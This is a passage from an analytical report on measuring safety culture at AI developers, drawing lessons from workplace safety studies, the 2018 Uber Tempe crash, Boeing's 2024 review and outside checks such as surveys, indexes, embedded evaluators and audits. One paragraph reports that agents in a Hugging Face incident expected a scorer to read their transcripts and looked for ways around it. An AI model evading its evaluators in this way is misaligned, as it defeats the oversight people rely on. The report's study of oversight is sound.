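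The group result was stronger when the accident figures came from official records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21), though only two samples used self-reports. The link is therefore probably not just a result of pessimistic people answering both sets of questions negatively. But an audit cited in the second meta-analysis suggests that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline. If the groups with the worst climate also hide the most injuries, the true link is stronger than the official records show.

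Christian and colleagues also found that workers who knew more about safety behaved more safely (a correlation of 0.61), but that their knowledge had no clear relationship with accidents (−0.11, from three samples with 461 people). So if a developer reports that 98% of its staff passed a safety course, that shows very little about its accident risk.

A correlation leaves open which came first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, noticed that many studies compared a survey with injuries that had happened before it. Such studies may have measured how injuries change people's opinions. They separated the two directions:

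- Earlier injuries and later group climate had a correlation of −0.29, from 10 results.
- Group climate and later injuries had a correlation of −0.24, from 11 results.

One study concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than safety climate predicts injuries, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the relationship runs in both directions. A survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026 would partly have measured their reaction to the Hugging Face breach, so an assessor needs surveys from before an incident as well as after it.

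A correlation of −0.24 is real but modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 groups with a worse-than-average safety climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 42 of every 100 with a better one. The correlation varied widely between workplaces, and Beus and colleagues could not rule out that some workplaces have none. The survey predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, which is a reason to repeat it more than once a year. The best single predictor was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.

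These findings carry over to AI only in part. The workers in these studies were mostly judging dangers to themselves, such as falls and burns. An unsafe AI evaluation can damage somebody else's server without hurting the engineer who started it, so staff at an AI developer may feel quite safe while their work endangers others. A survey of these staff would have to ask about danger to outsiders, and nobody has shown that answers to such questions predict AI incidents. A single company would struggle to test this, because it would need about 134 teams, each with enough incidents to count, to detect a correlation of −0.24 reliably.

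### Do recorders reduce accidents?

*Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) reports a field trial of recorders in company vehicles. It estimated that fitting them reduced accidents by about 20%, based on data on 1,836 accidents over roughly 3,100 vehicle-years.

SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, ran a trial with 840 vehicles, 270 of which carried a recorder. The researchers matched the seven fleets that got the devices with twelve control groups that did similar work, and compared each vehicle's accidents for at least a year before and a year after installation. Drivers knew that their employer could confront them with the data. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), SWOV's account of the trial, reports significant reductions in several fleets, but with rather wide confidence intervals.

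The study was well designed for its time, but it was not randomised. Fleet owners volunteered and paid for the recorders themselves, so they may have cared more about safety than other owners. Some may also have signed up after an unusually bad year, in which case accidents would probably have fallen anyway. The savings did vary with a fleet's earlier safety record.

How the recordings are used seems to matter more than the device. In a later summary of the research, SWOV cites a 20% reduction in crashes among lorry drivers, but no effect among young drivers for whom the data had no consequences. In a 2017 study, hazardous events fell by 50% or more among young people who were given feedback on their driving. AI developers might see a similar benefit. An engineer who knows that a colleague will go through her approvals with her the following week may read what she approves more carefully.

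The result does not apply to the agents. Those in the Hugging Face incident expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways around it. A developer therefore can't assume an agent will behave better because it is being recorded.

A developer could not easily repeat the trial either. The researchers could detect a 20% change only because the fleets had so many accidents, about six for every ten vehicle-years. A company with four serious incidents a year would need about 88 years with a recorder and 88 without one to detect the same improvement reliably. It would have to count near misses instead, which would raise the problem of honesty again.

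### Uber's unwatched cameras

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names her distraction as the probable cause. It also lists three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving unit, which did not adequately assess risk, oversee operators or guard against their becoming complacent. It attributes all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

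On paper, Uber had dealt with much of this. It banned phones and could dismiss anyone who used one at the wheel. It had a drug-testing policy, encouraged operators to report themselves and each other, and had fitted every car with a camera pointed at the operator. The practice was different:

- Supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber kept records only of the checks that found one.
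- Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It could have concluded that the problem was common and started regular checks.
- The operator in the crash had never taken a drug test for the company, and nobody asked her to take one afterwards.
- The unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

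The recorder was working, and supervisors could have used it with modest effort. The operator looked down for nearly a third of the fatal trip. A supervisor who checked five random moments of a trip like that would have had a better than 80% chance of seeing her look down at least once. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so reviewing five minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes. Nobody knows whether she had behaved the same way on earlier trips, because the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked.

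Uber's safety culture also showed in the decisions it made under pressure. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person's job had been to note unusual events, and Uber argued that a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do. But the second person had also watched the road, and might have objected to the television show. Engineers had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with theirs, and their own system did not fully replace it. Each decision had a technical reason, but together they left the company relying on one person's attention.

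Investigators may find a bad culture more easily once they know that somebody died, but most of the evidence here existed before the crash. An assessor who visited in February 2018 and asked for the safety plan and a list of the month's video checks would have received neither.

After the crash, Uber stopped testing for nine months. It then put two people back in each car, turned the factory braking on again and limited its tests to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

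### Boeing's safety system on paper

Unlike Uber's unit, which had almost no formal safety system, Boeing had an elaborate one. After two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people at six sites, and reported in February 2024.

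The panel accepted that Boeing's written procedures followed international and American standards for managing safety. But it found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Many employees could not explain the safety system or their part in it, and frequent changes to the procedures confused people. The panel judged Boeing against Reason's components of a safety culture, including reporting and just culture, and found that the company had implemented them inadequately.

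Some Boeing engineers approve designs on behalf of the aviation regulator, so they have to be free to refuse. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel judged this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. To detect this, an assessor would have had to compare the engineers' objections with their later pay, not just read the anti-retaliation policy.

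The experts did not investigate the accident seven weeks before their report, when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 over Oregon, so their findings don't explain it. But the findings weren't written in response to it either. Their main strength is the number of interviews, but the experts had no comparable figures for another manufacturer, so readers can't tell how much worse Boeing was than its competitors.

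### What outsiders can check at AI developers

AI developers now face several outside checks, which differ in how close the assessors get to the daily work.

| Check | What assessors can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-culture measure in the EU code of practice | Survey results, use of reporting channels, whistleblower policy | That staff felt free to answer honestly, and that the company reported the bad results |
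| AI Safety Index | Published policies and test results, and companies' answers to a questionnaire | That people follow the policies |
| Embedded evaluators | Decisions and alerts as they happen, within the agreed access | That nobody keeps important meetings, records or colleagues from them |
| Illinois audits | Records of the period under audit | That the records are complete |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives sensible examples of evidence for one. Anonymous surveys should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, people should use the internal channels, and the company should act on what they report. It should also inform workers of its whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who goes to the authorities. But these are only examples, so a company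 can emphasise the ones that suit it. Surveys can also mislead. If 600 of 1,000 employees respond and 90% of them are comfortable speaking up, the company can report 90%, but if only half of the other 400 are comfortable, the true figure is 74%. The EU's AI Office should at least ask for the response rate, broken down by team.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. The index makes companies easy to compare and embarrasses those that publish nothing. But the experts mostly grade what companies disclose. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full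 whistleblowing policy. Readers could not have learned from that policy how executives would treat the two employees who reportedly warned them about monitoring in 2026, or why the company would fire three safety researchers that October.

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than surveys or published policies reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. An evaluator who is present during an alert can watch people decide whether to stop the run. The value of this access depends on whether evaluators can choose which meetings and records they see, talk to staff without a manager present, and publish without the company's approval. Staff also need to know that they can speak freely. Tomek Korbak's claim that OpenAI fired him over the way he communicated with METR will make some of them hesitate, whether or not it is accurate.

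The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at the country's nuclear power plants, and the operators can't send them away. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had taken years, and inspectors had been based at the plant the whole time. Evaluators based at an AI developer may also miss problems if they get used to the same warning signs as the staff, so developers should replace them every few years.

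Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, unless Congress replaces state laws on frontier AI before then. Audits are most useful when a company has made a specific promise, such as a time limit for stopping a run, because the auditor can check the records against it. They are least useful when the company chooses which records to show. At Uber, an auditor who saw only the phone policy would have found no problem, but asking for every video check from a particular week would have revealed one.

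Auditors and embedded evaluators could take less on trust by running the drills themselves. The auditor would pick the old run from the computing bills, and the evaluator would set off the alarm without warning the team on call.
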